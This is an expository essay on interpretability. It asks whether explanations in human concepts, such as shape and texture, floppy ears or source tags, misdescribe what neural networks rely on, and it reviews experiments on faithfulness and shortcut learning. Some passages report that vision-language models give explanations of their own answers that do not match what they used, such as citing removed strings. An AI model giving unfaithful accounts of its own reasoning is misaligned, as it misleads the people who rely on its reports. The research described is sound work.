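# Do Explanations in Human Concepts Misdescribe What AI Models Rely On?

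## How explanation methods describe a neural network in human terms

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network learns from data, and nobody writes down the rules it follows, so researchers have to recover those rules, or some usable part of them, after training. Many of their methods describe the results in familiar words, such as "stripes" or "wheel" for a network that sorts photographs, and "refusal" or "deception" for a language model. Such a word can name what the network computes or something that only tends to occur alongside it, and researchers disagree about how often the latter happens.

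*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article, examines how GoogLeNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, processes a photograph of a Labrador retriever. It displays which of the network's internal detectors contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". One of them responded to what looked like floppy ears, so the natural interpretation is that the network recognised the dog partly by its ears, much as a person might.

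Another experiment from the same year casts doubt on that reading. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested GoogLeNet and other networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. When GoogLeNet's answer matched one of the two objects, it matched the surface 68.8% of the time and the outline 31.2%. People chose the outline 95.9% of the time. One of the pictures shows a cat with an elephant's skin. *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (2019) reprints the scores, which were 71.1% for "tabby cat" on the ordinary cat photograph and 63.9% for "Indian elephant" on the altered one.

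Suppose the label for some dog depends on the pattern of its fur, and the ear detector is active only because ears have fur on them. The classifier would label the dog correctly, but an explanation citing its ears would be wrong, even though it sounds right. Neither paper shows that this happened with the Labrador. The doctored pictures show which cue a network follows when two conflict, but not what it needs in an ordinary photograph. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) adds the objection that these pictures seem to contain disproportionately more texture than shape.

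### Layers, activations and scores

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The first list is the input, which for an image is the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The last is a list of output scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. In a language model, the scores are for possible next words or pieces of words. Each list in between, produced by one layer for a given input, is called an activation. In an image network, an activation can be pictured as a cube of numbers, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the detector, or "channel", applied at that position.

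Anyone who has the weights can compute all of this exactly, but the result doesn't help much. GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neurons, and no reader could use a complete printout of their values for one picture of a Labrador. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, observe that the exact computation is as good a program of the network's behaviour as one could hope for, yet researchers don't consider the network understood just because they have it. They compare it to the nematode *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the worm's entire nervous system but have not been able to work out from the map alone how the worm works. An explanation has to leave out most of the numbers, and somebody has to choose what to keep.

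### The families of method

Researchers can start with a part of the network and try to work out what it does, or start with a human-nameable concept (a category people can already state briefly) and look for a part that matches it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to classify much of the field.

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, highlight the pixels that did most to raise a class score. They show which parts of the image mattered, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over a cat's ear could mean the model relied on the ear's shape, its fur, or the edge it makes against the wall behind.

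To make a synthetic image, a program adjusts a picture step by step until a single unit inside the network is as active as it can get. A person then decides what the picture resembles. The "floppy ear" detector got its name from such a picture.

Concept vector methods start with a human concept and look for it in the network. A researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, finds the direction in the activations that separates the two sets, and measures whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". This can make a network easier to understand. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe a test with two networks, one of which classified pictures by the object in them and the other by a caption printed underneath. Fifty people had to work out which network did which. Almost everyone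 got it right with concept scores, compared with 52% with heatmaps, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Learned dictionaries don't require a word list in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The items have no names at first, so a person or a language model labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

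The newest family of methods produces written descriptions. The simplest version is to ask a language model why it answered as it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model turns an activation into a short text and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards both models when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

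### Where human categories enter

Human categories can enter an explanation through the available vocabulary, the example data, the constraints on the explanation's form, and the people or models that label and score the result.

The vocabulary is the most obvious of these. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers" for a cat. A separate image-and-text model marks where each concept seems to be in each picture, and the tool fits the classifier's activations to those maps to find a direction for each concept. If the classifier responds to something that is not among the 25, the explanation cannot include it. The method still does well on tests that an invented vocabulary should fail. On 500 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection,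 removing the top-ranked named concepts damaged the classifier's predictions nearly as much as removing the top unnamed factors from the best rival method (0.902 against 0.939). Adding concepts back in order of rank restored the predictions slightly better (0.973 against 0.952). The directions therefore matter to the classifier, but the tests don't show that "pointy ears" is the right name for one of them, because they change the activations rather than the picture. A direction fitted to the region around the ears may also represent the fur there.

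The example data can mislead even when the word list is good. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures that never contained a certain artefact, the view through a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to use it. They then audited the classifier on pictures into which they had pasted the artefact, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method, which scores each concept while taking the others and the diagnosis into account, kept it under 1%. The artefact was decodable, meaning that a separate classifier could recover it from the activations, so the probe assigned it importance even though the skin-cancer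 classifier did not use it. A proxy concept is a named concept that gets credit in this way because it correlates with the feature the model does use.

The same problem occurs in text models. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

Constraints on the form of an explanation are easier to overlook because they look like technical details. In the Labrador demonstration, researchers grouped neurons with a method that allows only positive values, partly because the groups then seemed more meaningful to them. A sparse autoencoder is limited to a few dictionary items at a time, on the assumption that short lists are easier to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the natural language autoencoder's training objective requires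 its explanations to be readable or even related to the activation's content. The readable English comes from summaries that another model wrote for the start of training, and from a penalty for drifting away from their style. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, experimenters replaced those summaries with deliberately false ones. The system still recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for the normal version, but over 99% of its claims about the input text were wrong. The experiment used one fairly small model, but it shows how much the starting summaries can shape the wording of the explanations.

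A heatmap contains no words, so the people who read it supply their own. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who looked at heatmaps over cats and horses described them in terms of ears, legs and fur. Labelling a unit by the examples that activate it most strongly also leaves room for interpretation, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project their own understanding onto a model that uses unfamiliar concepts. They also cite evidence that this procedure often yields sensible-sounding labels for arbitrarily chosen directions, which makes it hard to treat such a label as a discovery about the network.

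Scoring the labels afterwards catches some labelling errors. The usual score measures how well a label predicts when the unit will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a test cannot distinguish a label for what the unit does from a label for something correlated with it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation matches the computation that produces the model's output, while a plausible explanation makes sense to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularize this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They complain that researchers often measure plausibility but report it as faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the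 explanation.

In one invented case, a system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though everything the highlights indicated about the model's reasoning would be false.

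*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) provides real cases. The experimenters ask a model that handles both images and text a question about a picture and have it explain its answer. They then edit the feature that the explanation cites and ask again. One model identified a racket by its stringed hitting surface. After the experimenters replaced the strings with a solid paddle, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings. A model can pass without changing its answer, since a car without headlights is still a car, but its new explanation must not rely on the removed feature. The best of six models, all from 2025 or earlier, passed 60% of the time, and the others passed between 44% and 57% of the time. A failure could also mean that the model misperceived the edited picture, and the experimenters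 stress that a pass does not prove that the explanation reflects the internal computation.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes language models' explanations of their own answers plausible by default, but not necessarily faithful to how the models reached those answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

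An explanation can also be faithful but sound wrong, though this case gets less attention. Some image classifiers identify certain fish by the fingers of the angler holding them up. An explanation that cites the fingers is faithful to how such a classifier works, but most people would think it was mistaken. In the extreme case, a full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless as an explanation. Any procedure that discards explanations because they sound odd will therefore discard some true ones.

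### The charge

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because every explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, the two must differ on some inputs. They conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that looking for single counterexamples is unproductive because they always exist. An explanation is therefore not faulty just because it leaves things out, and one bad label is only weak evidence against the method that produced it.

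Critics argue that when explanations are wrong, they tend to err towards familiar concepts, making a model look more like a person than it is. The result is an imposed category: a human-nameable concept that an explanation attributes to a model although the model's behaviour depends on something else. Hewitt and colleagues hold a strong version of this view. They expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share will turn out to differ on careful inspection, and they suspect researchers of wanting to find human-like things. But they take it as a premise that human and machine concepts differ. They object to short, ready-made labels, though they grant that ordinary language could probably describe any machine concept at sufficient length.

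The dog example from the beginning shows two ways an explanation in human concepts can misdescribe a network. If the explanation names the ears when the network relied on the fur pattern, it uses the wrong human concept, and a better word list would fix it. If the network instead relied on some statistical regularity of the coat that no one has a name for, adding more existing words to the list would not help.

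Counting wrong labels cannot settle the matter either, because a method that can only output familiar words will make all its mistakes in familiar words, whatever the network is doing. A fair test needs either cases where the truth is known, such as a network with a planted artefact, or a method that can return "none of these". The claim that human concepts misdescribe what models rely on gains support if changing the named concept does not affect the output but changing something unnamed does, and if this happens across many models more often than the opposite error, where an explanation misses a human concept that the model uses. It also gains support if a method gives familiar labels to random directions.

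Some interventions change a model's output as the human label predicts, which is evidence against the claim that such labels misdescribe what the model relies on. Šekrst and Geld describe one on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and an internal feature that researchers had labelled "Texas" was active as it produced the answer. When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the answer became "Sacramento". One weakness is that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original. But the changed answer came from the original model, and a wrong label could easily have failed this test.

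Confirming that a model uses each named concept does not show how much of the model those concepts cover. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is the above-chance accuracy recoverable from the concepts alone, divided by the model's own above-chance accuracy. Their example is a model that looks at a row of coin flips and outputs whether the number of heads is odd. An explanation that names all but one of the flips scores zero, even though the model uses every flip it names. The part an explanation does not account for is its unexplained remainder. A large remainder may mean that the model depends on a concept missing from the list or, as Rane and colleagues caution, that the listed concepts are present in a form too nonlinear for the method to detect.

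## Shape, texture and what it means to rely on a feature

Researchers have often used a network's choices on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, to infer what it relies on in ordinary photographs. But a network can follow a cue in conflict pictures without relying on it in ordinary ones. The claim that a feature can be decoded from the network's activations is weaker than the claim that the network follows it in conflict pictures or the claim that it relies on it in ordinary photographs.

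A toy classifier shows how the three differ. Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "elephant" by adding up evidence. Cat fur adds 2 to the total and elephant skin subtracts 2. A cat's outline adds 1 and an elephant's outline subtracts 1. If the total is positive, the answer is "cat". An early layer also registers colour, but the later layers give it no weight.

Colour can be decoded from this network but has no effect on its answer. When shape and texture conflict, the network always follows texture, which is a cue preference. For example, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin totals −1, so the answer is "elephant". An ordinary cat photograph totals 3, and with the fur smoothed away it still totals 1, so the answer stays "cat". The network therefore doesn't rely on texture, if reliance means that performance drops when a feature is removed and the rest is kept. By the same definition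 it doesn't rely on shape, since the fur alone would give 2. This measure can mislead, because removing features one at a time makes both look unnecessary when either would be enough.

Something similar happens in real networks. Most work on this question studies convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide the same small detectors across every part of an image. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested AlexNet, an early CNN, on pictures that combined one object's outline with another's surface. When AlexNet's answer matched either object, it matched the outline only 37.5% of the time, even though the outline was easier to decode from its convolutional layers. A simple classifier that read those layers identified the outline's category with 77.9% accuracy and the surface's with 65.6%.

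A feature can be decodable even before a network has learned anything. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. They could decode either letter from the activations of an untrained AlexNet more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

### From shape to texture

Networks at first appeared to favour shape, as children do. Children who learn a new word tend to extend it to things of the same shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted a psychologists' test of this tendency for Inception, a network from the same family as GoogLeNet. Each trial had a probe object and two candidates, one with the probe's shape and one with its colour. The experimenters checked which candidate's activations were closer to the probe's.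 The shape match was closer in 68% of trials with photographs from a developmental psychology laboratory and 97% of trials with photographs from the web.

The competing cue was colour, so this result is not evidence about texture. The preference for shape also varied with the network's random starting weights. Fifteen copies that differed only in those weights reached almost the same accuracy, but their preference on the laboratory photographs averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

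A year later, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* tested shape against texture instead of colour. The experimenters started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four CNNs had classified correctly. They combined these using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, to make 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and clicked one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer and didn't mention shape or texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, matched the shape, compared with about 96% of people's.

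These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither object. When Hermann and colleagues ran their own ResNet-50 on images from this set, it named the outline's object 11.7% of the time, the surface's object 48.4% of the time, and something else about 40% of the time.

The 2018 experiments also showed that training could reverse the preference for texture. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer predicted its label. When a ResNet-50 trained on these images gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the original preference for texture had to come at least partly from the training data.

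Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in ordinary training practice. Networks usually train on random crops of photographs. Some crops cover as little as 8% of the photograph and often cut off the outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's outline share from 19.5% to 28.4%. A combination of larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing convolution with attention made little difference. Hermann and Lampinen found that CNNs do not always pick up texture first. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well in artificial data, shape was easier to decode from the trained network than texture.

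*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still describes the texture bias as inherent to the convolutional architecture. In its experiments, though, the effect of favouring shape depended heavily on the task. A network modified to favour shape did 3.1 percentage points better than the standard one on sketches but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds, many of which have similar outlines.

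*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely each unit's responses in a ResNet-50 agreed across pairs of pictures that shared either shape or texture, but not both. It estimated that 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in the final stage encode shape and 692 encode texture. After the network was trained on repainted photographs, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The researchers also froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a small add-on to trace the silhouettes of objects from its activations. The add-on scored 79.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true silhouettes, compared with 82.2 when the whole network was trained for the task. An add-on attached to a network with random weights scored 58.0, so the add-on itself accounts for some of the success, but the ordinary network's activations clearly contain a good deal of shape information.

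None of this shows that the classifier uses the silhouette. Researchers can confuse encoding a feature with using it because they call both "bias". Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, define a model's bias as the proportion of its units that encode shape or texture, and say this measure reveals which features the model emphasises. In the 2018 experiment, "bias" refers to a model's answers on conflict images. A network can score high on one measure and low on the other, as AlexNet did.

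### Taking a feature away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the experiment with conflict images. First, style transfer carried over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, such as recognisable parts of a chair. Second, the transferred style covered the background as well as the object, so the surface category took up more of the picture than the outline category. Third, the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

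They instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid was meant to destroy global shape, and a 6×6 grid was meant to destroy local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is designed to keep edges sharp, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The test set had 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph and chose from written category names instead of icons.

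The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

| | 3×3 shuffle (global shape) | 6×6 shuffle (local shape) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
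| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Smoothing away texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while shuffling small tiles reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks mainly rely on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. They also suppressed two features at once, which helps with the redundancy problem in the toy example. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour.

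The ranking did not hold when the experimenters trained the same architecture from scratch on medical and satellite images. The medical classifiers generally depended more on colour, which is plausible for stained tissue and skin lesions, but not for chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Texture smoothing impaired the satellite classifiers much more than the classifiers of everyday photographs, which is not surprising because fields and residential areas look like patterns from above.

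The study has weaknesses, several of them acknowledged in the paper. Suppression reduces a feature without eliminating it. Shuffling creates sharp seams between tiles, which might cause a network to make errors regardless of which features it normally relies on. Some modern training routines blank out parts of pictures, which may have prepared the networks trained this way for scrambled input. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and these may contain more redundant cues than usual.

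The experiment also suppressed shape more than texture. When the experimenters checked their methods at nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture by their measures, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that used both features equally could lose more from the shuffle simply because the shuffle was harsher.

The tile sizes give a rough idea of what "local shape" means. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the tiles were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. ResNet-50 did fairly well with the larger tiles and badly with the smaller ones. If the seams between tiles don't explain this difference, much of the information the model needs fits inside a 75-pixel tile but not a 37-pixel one. In a photograph where a dog fills the frame, a feature of that size might be an ear or a muzzle.

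Burgert and colleagues count structure of this size as shape. The 2018 paper defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and explicitly allowed the repeated elements to have shapes of their own. A picture crowded with bottles therefore counted as a "bottle texture". A network with a good detector for single bottles would respond to that picture, and the conflict test would score its answer as texture. The shuffling test would score the same detector as local shape.

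### The replies

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agreed that the conflict images are flawed and added evidence from people. They asked 88 participants to name the shape or the texture in such images and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on which texture an image shows, it is hard to know what a network's choice of texture means. They also pointed out that a ratio doesn't show how well a model recognises either feature, since a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

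Their replacement images are meant to isolate each cue. The images include ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct label among all its labels. On this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly balanced between shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

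The new images are clearer, but they test something somewhat different. A network can recognise clocks by shape as well as it recognises strawberries by surface, and still depend mostly on one cue when classifying a dog. Kim and colleagues also validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods expected to increase shape preference did so, which builds some of those expectations into the test.

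Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, addressed the problem of unequal damage. They sought to compare a loss of texture with a loss of shape that removed the same amount of information about an object's category. To estimate that amount, they described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements that involve no trained neural network. They then computed J, the ratio of the spread between categories to the spread within them, which is high when the categories are easy to tell apart. Their damage index is 1 − J(altered)/J(original), so 0 means no damage and larger values mean more.

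They then compared blurring the image, which suppresses texture, with warping it, which disrupts shape. At matched levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. This supported the earlier conclusion that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

The reversal is hard to attribute to the new scale alone, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced the edge-preserving filter with a Gaussian blur and the shuffled tiles with the warp. Even at a single setting of each, before any matching, the five CNNs kept on average 68.3% of their accuracy under the blur and 72.3% under the warp, so the choice of alterations may account for much of the change. A Gaussian blur also damages contours. In the checks by Burgert and colleagues, it left 66% of the shape measure, while the bilateral filter left 80%. The warp, unlike the shuffle, keeps neighbouring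 parts together. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, photographs and hand-designed measurements they chose.

The argument has changed how some researchers describe their results. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method moved a network's answers on conflict images towards shape, and explicitly calls this a shift in preference, not reduced reliance on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which appeared a month later, reports a similar shift but calls it reduced texture reliance. The conflict test on its own supports only the claim about preference.

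### Models that combine vision and language

Most of the networks in this dispute can only sort pictures into fixed classes. Later image models often learn from text as well, and the results of one of them, CLIP, were within about three percentage points of people's on every test in the suppression experiment. This is some of the best evidence here that a network can depend on broadly the same kinds of feature as people, though it isn't proof, since two observers can lose equal amounts of accuracy for different reasons. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in all six models they tested from two large families, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). But on the old conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models showed a statistically significant preference for shape.

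Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that their preference for shape or texture depends on the language model and the wording of the prompt, as well as on the component that processes the image.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the conflict method to seven other pairs or groups of cues. It tested open models from the Gemma, Qwen and InternVL families and collected ten human answers for every picture. In one test, a picture of an object had the name of a different object printed across it. People chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, Gemma-4-12B 93.4% and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% depending on the model's size. In another test, each picture combined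 the coarse structure of one image with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse structure 79.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%.

The experimenters then told the models which cue to use. Gemma-4-12B followed the printed word in 6.6% of its answers without the instruction and 98.7% with it. An explanation that this model "looks at the object and not the writing" would be right without the instruction but badly wrong with it. Instructions to use the coarse structure had much less effect, raising its share from 44.1% to 56.5%.

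The difference is partly explained by how easily each cue can be decoded. Several of the cues that resisted instructions were hard for a simple classifier to recover from the image information that reaches the language model. However, when Gavrikov and colleagues added a few trained inputs to the otherwise frozen image component, they could steer the choice between coarse structure and fine detail, and between foreground and background, 87% to 99% of the time. The image component could evidently extract these cues, even though little of the information was reaching the language model in an easily decoded form. Decoding tests can therefore miss information that a network is able to use, as well as detect information that it doesn't use.

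### Ordinary correction or a deeper mismatch?

"Shape" and "texture" may be the wrong words for what networks do. Both are human categories, and researchers drew the line between them in different places. Islam and colleagues used "shape" to mean the silhouette. The 2018 paper included the inner contours that show an object's three-dimensional form. Burgert and colleagues added the contours of small parts, and Kim and colleagues defined shape as geometry that doesn't repeat. An ear can count as shape or texture, depending on its size in the picture and whether there are more ears next to it.

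The measurements hardly conflict. ResNet-50 usually picks the category that matches the surface in the 2018 images, and it usually fails when a picture is cut into 37-pixel tiles. Researchers disagreed largely about what to call the feature the network was using.

A sceptic could reply that this is how science normally works. Somebody proposed a simple account, others found confounds in the experiment, and the replacement experiments had confounds too. This isn't peculiar to neural networks, and we can explain it without supposing that they see in an alien way. The criticisms were specific and testable, and they led to useful distinctions that people can understand, such as the one between global and local shape.

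I think most of this reply is right.

None of these experiments looked for features beyond human description, so their disagreement is not evidence that networks use such features. Each experiment altered or compared cues that the experimenters had already named, so no result could have come out as "neither". The closest to an exception is the estimate by Islam and colleagues, which assigns about half of ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions to neither shape nor texture. But their formula includes a fixed baseline, and every network they report has a similar remainder, so the remainder can't count as a discovery of unnamed features.

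The reply does not fully answer the worry, though. If researchers were converging on a fixed quantity, later estimates should agree better than earlier ones, and so far they don't. Two papers from 2026 reached different conclusions about ResNet-50 within four months of each other. Ritter and colleagues had suggested at the outset that the properties a network learns are likely to be complex combinations of features, which people often can't describe intuitively. If so, the question "how much does it rely on texture?" may have no stable answer, because the network's own distinctions don't match what people mean by "texture". The conflicting results are consistent with this explanation, but they could also come from a series of imperfect experiments.

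In the case of the Labrador and the "floppy ear" detector, the 2018 result made the ear look like a doubtful explanation and the fur a likely one. The shuffling result makes the ear plausible again, since an ear is about the right size to stay intact in a large tile but not in a small one. "Texture" was also a short human label for a network's behaviour, so people who used it to debunk other labels risked imposing a category too.

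A longer description fits ResNet-50 better than either "shape" or "texture". The phrase "contours and markings about the size of an ear, with less weight on how the parts fit together" is ordinary English and accounts for much of what the model does in both the conflict test and the shuffling test. It could still be wrong, particularly if the seams between tiles caused most of the damage in the shuffling test. But in this case, human vocabulary seems to fall short mainly when the description is limited to a single word.

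## Shortcuts, invisible patterns and methods that filter them out

The shape and texture experiments compared features that researchers had chosen in advance. Research on shortcuts shows that a model can also rely on features nobody thought to test. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when position no longer matched the label, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

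A network could classify those training pictures by at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on ordinary test pictures, so those pictures can't show which one the network uses. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right choice either. That expectation comes from people, so a rule is a shortcut only relative to what somebody wanted the network to learn.

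Researchers have made the same mistake about animals. Geirhos and colleagues relate an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and colour was a proxy concept that seemed to explain their behaviour because it correlated with the odour.

Many shortcuts are easy to describe in ordinary words once somebody points them out. Some classifiers recognise cows partly by the grass around them. One pneumonia classifier had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make a reasonable guess. An explanation can mention the grass or the token. Other shortcuts are high-frequency patterns (changes in brightness or colour from one pixel to the next), which can be almost invisible to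 people. If a model relies on one of these, an explanation in familiar words will either leave it out or attribute its effect to something else.

### Shortcuts that people can name

Researchers often call reliance on an unintended cue the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

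In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar case in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, both of which recognised horses well. For each photograph, they computed a heatmap by passing the class score backwards through the model and dividing it among the pixels. The network's heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

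The researchers then tested this explanation. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The source tag is a concept people can name, and removing or adding it affected the older classifier's output as the explanation predicted.

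The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They then had a program group the heatmaps by similarity, and one group of aeroplane pictures stood out because the relevant pixels lay along the borders. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. A list of aeroplane concepts drawn up beforehand would probably have included "wing" and "sky", but not "padding". The heatmaps could reveal the network's reliance on padding because they didn't depend on such a list.

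Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the effect in models that learn without labels for any particular task. Developers build many different classifiers on such a model, and all of them can inherit its shortcuts. One model, PubMedCLIP, had learned from medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative cases from one of its two sources of X-rays. The researchers used a version of the heatmap that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on the scans.

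The original CLIP model also matched pictures by the text in them. It treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a written logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP was 85.0% accurate on the original photographs and 80.5% accurate after the researchers added a logo to every picture. After they removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the added logos and 85.0% with them. The repair was based on the explanation, so its success is strong evidence that the explanation was right.

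Their results for fish are harder to interpret. The heatmaps suggested that CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in the photographs and not to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for the classifier built on BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for the one built on SimCLR. The people had therefore been helping, but both classifiers could still sort most of the pictures into 16 kinds of fish when every picture contained a person. The models' activations must have contained a lot of other information that the heatmaps did not show.

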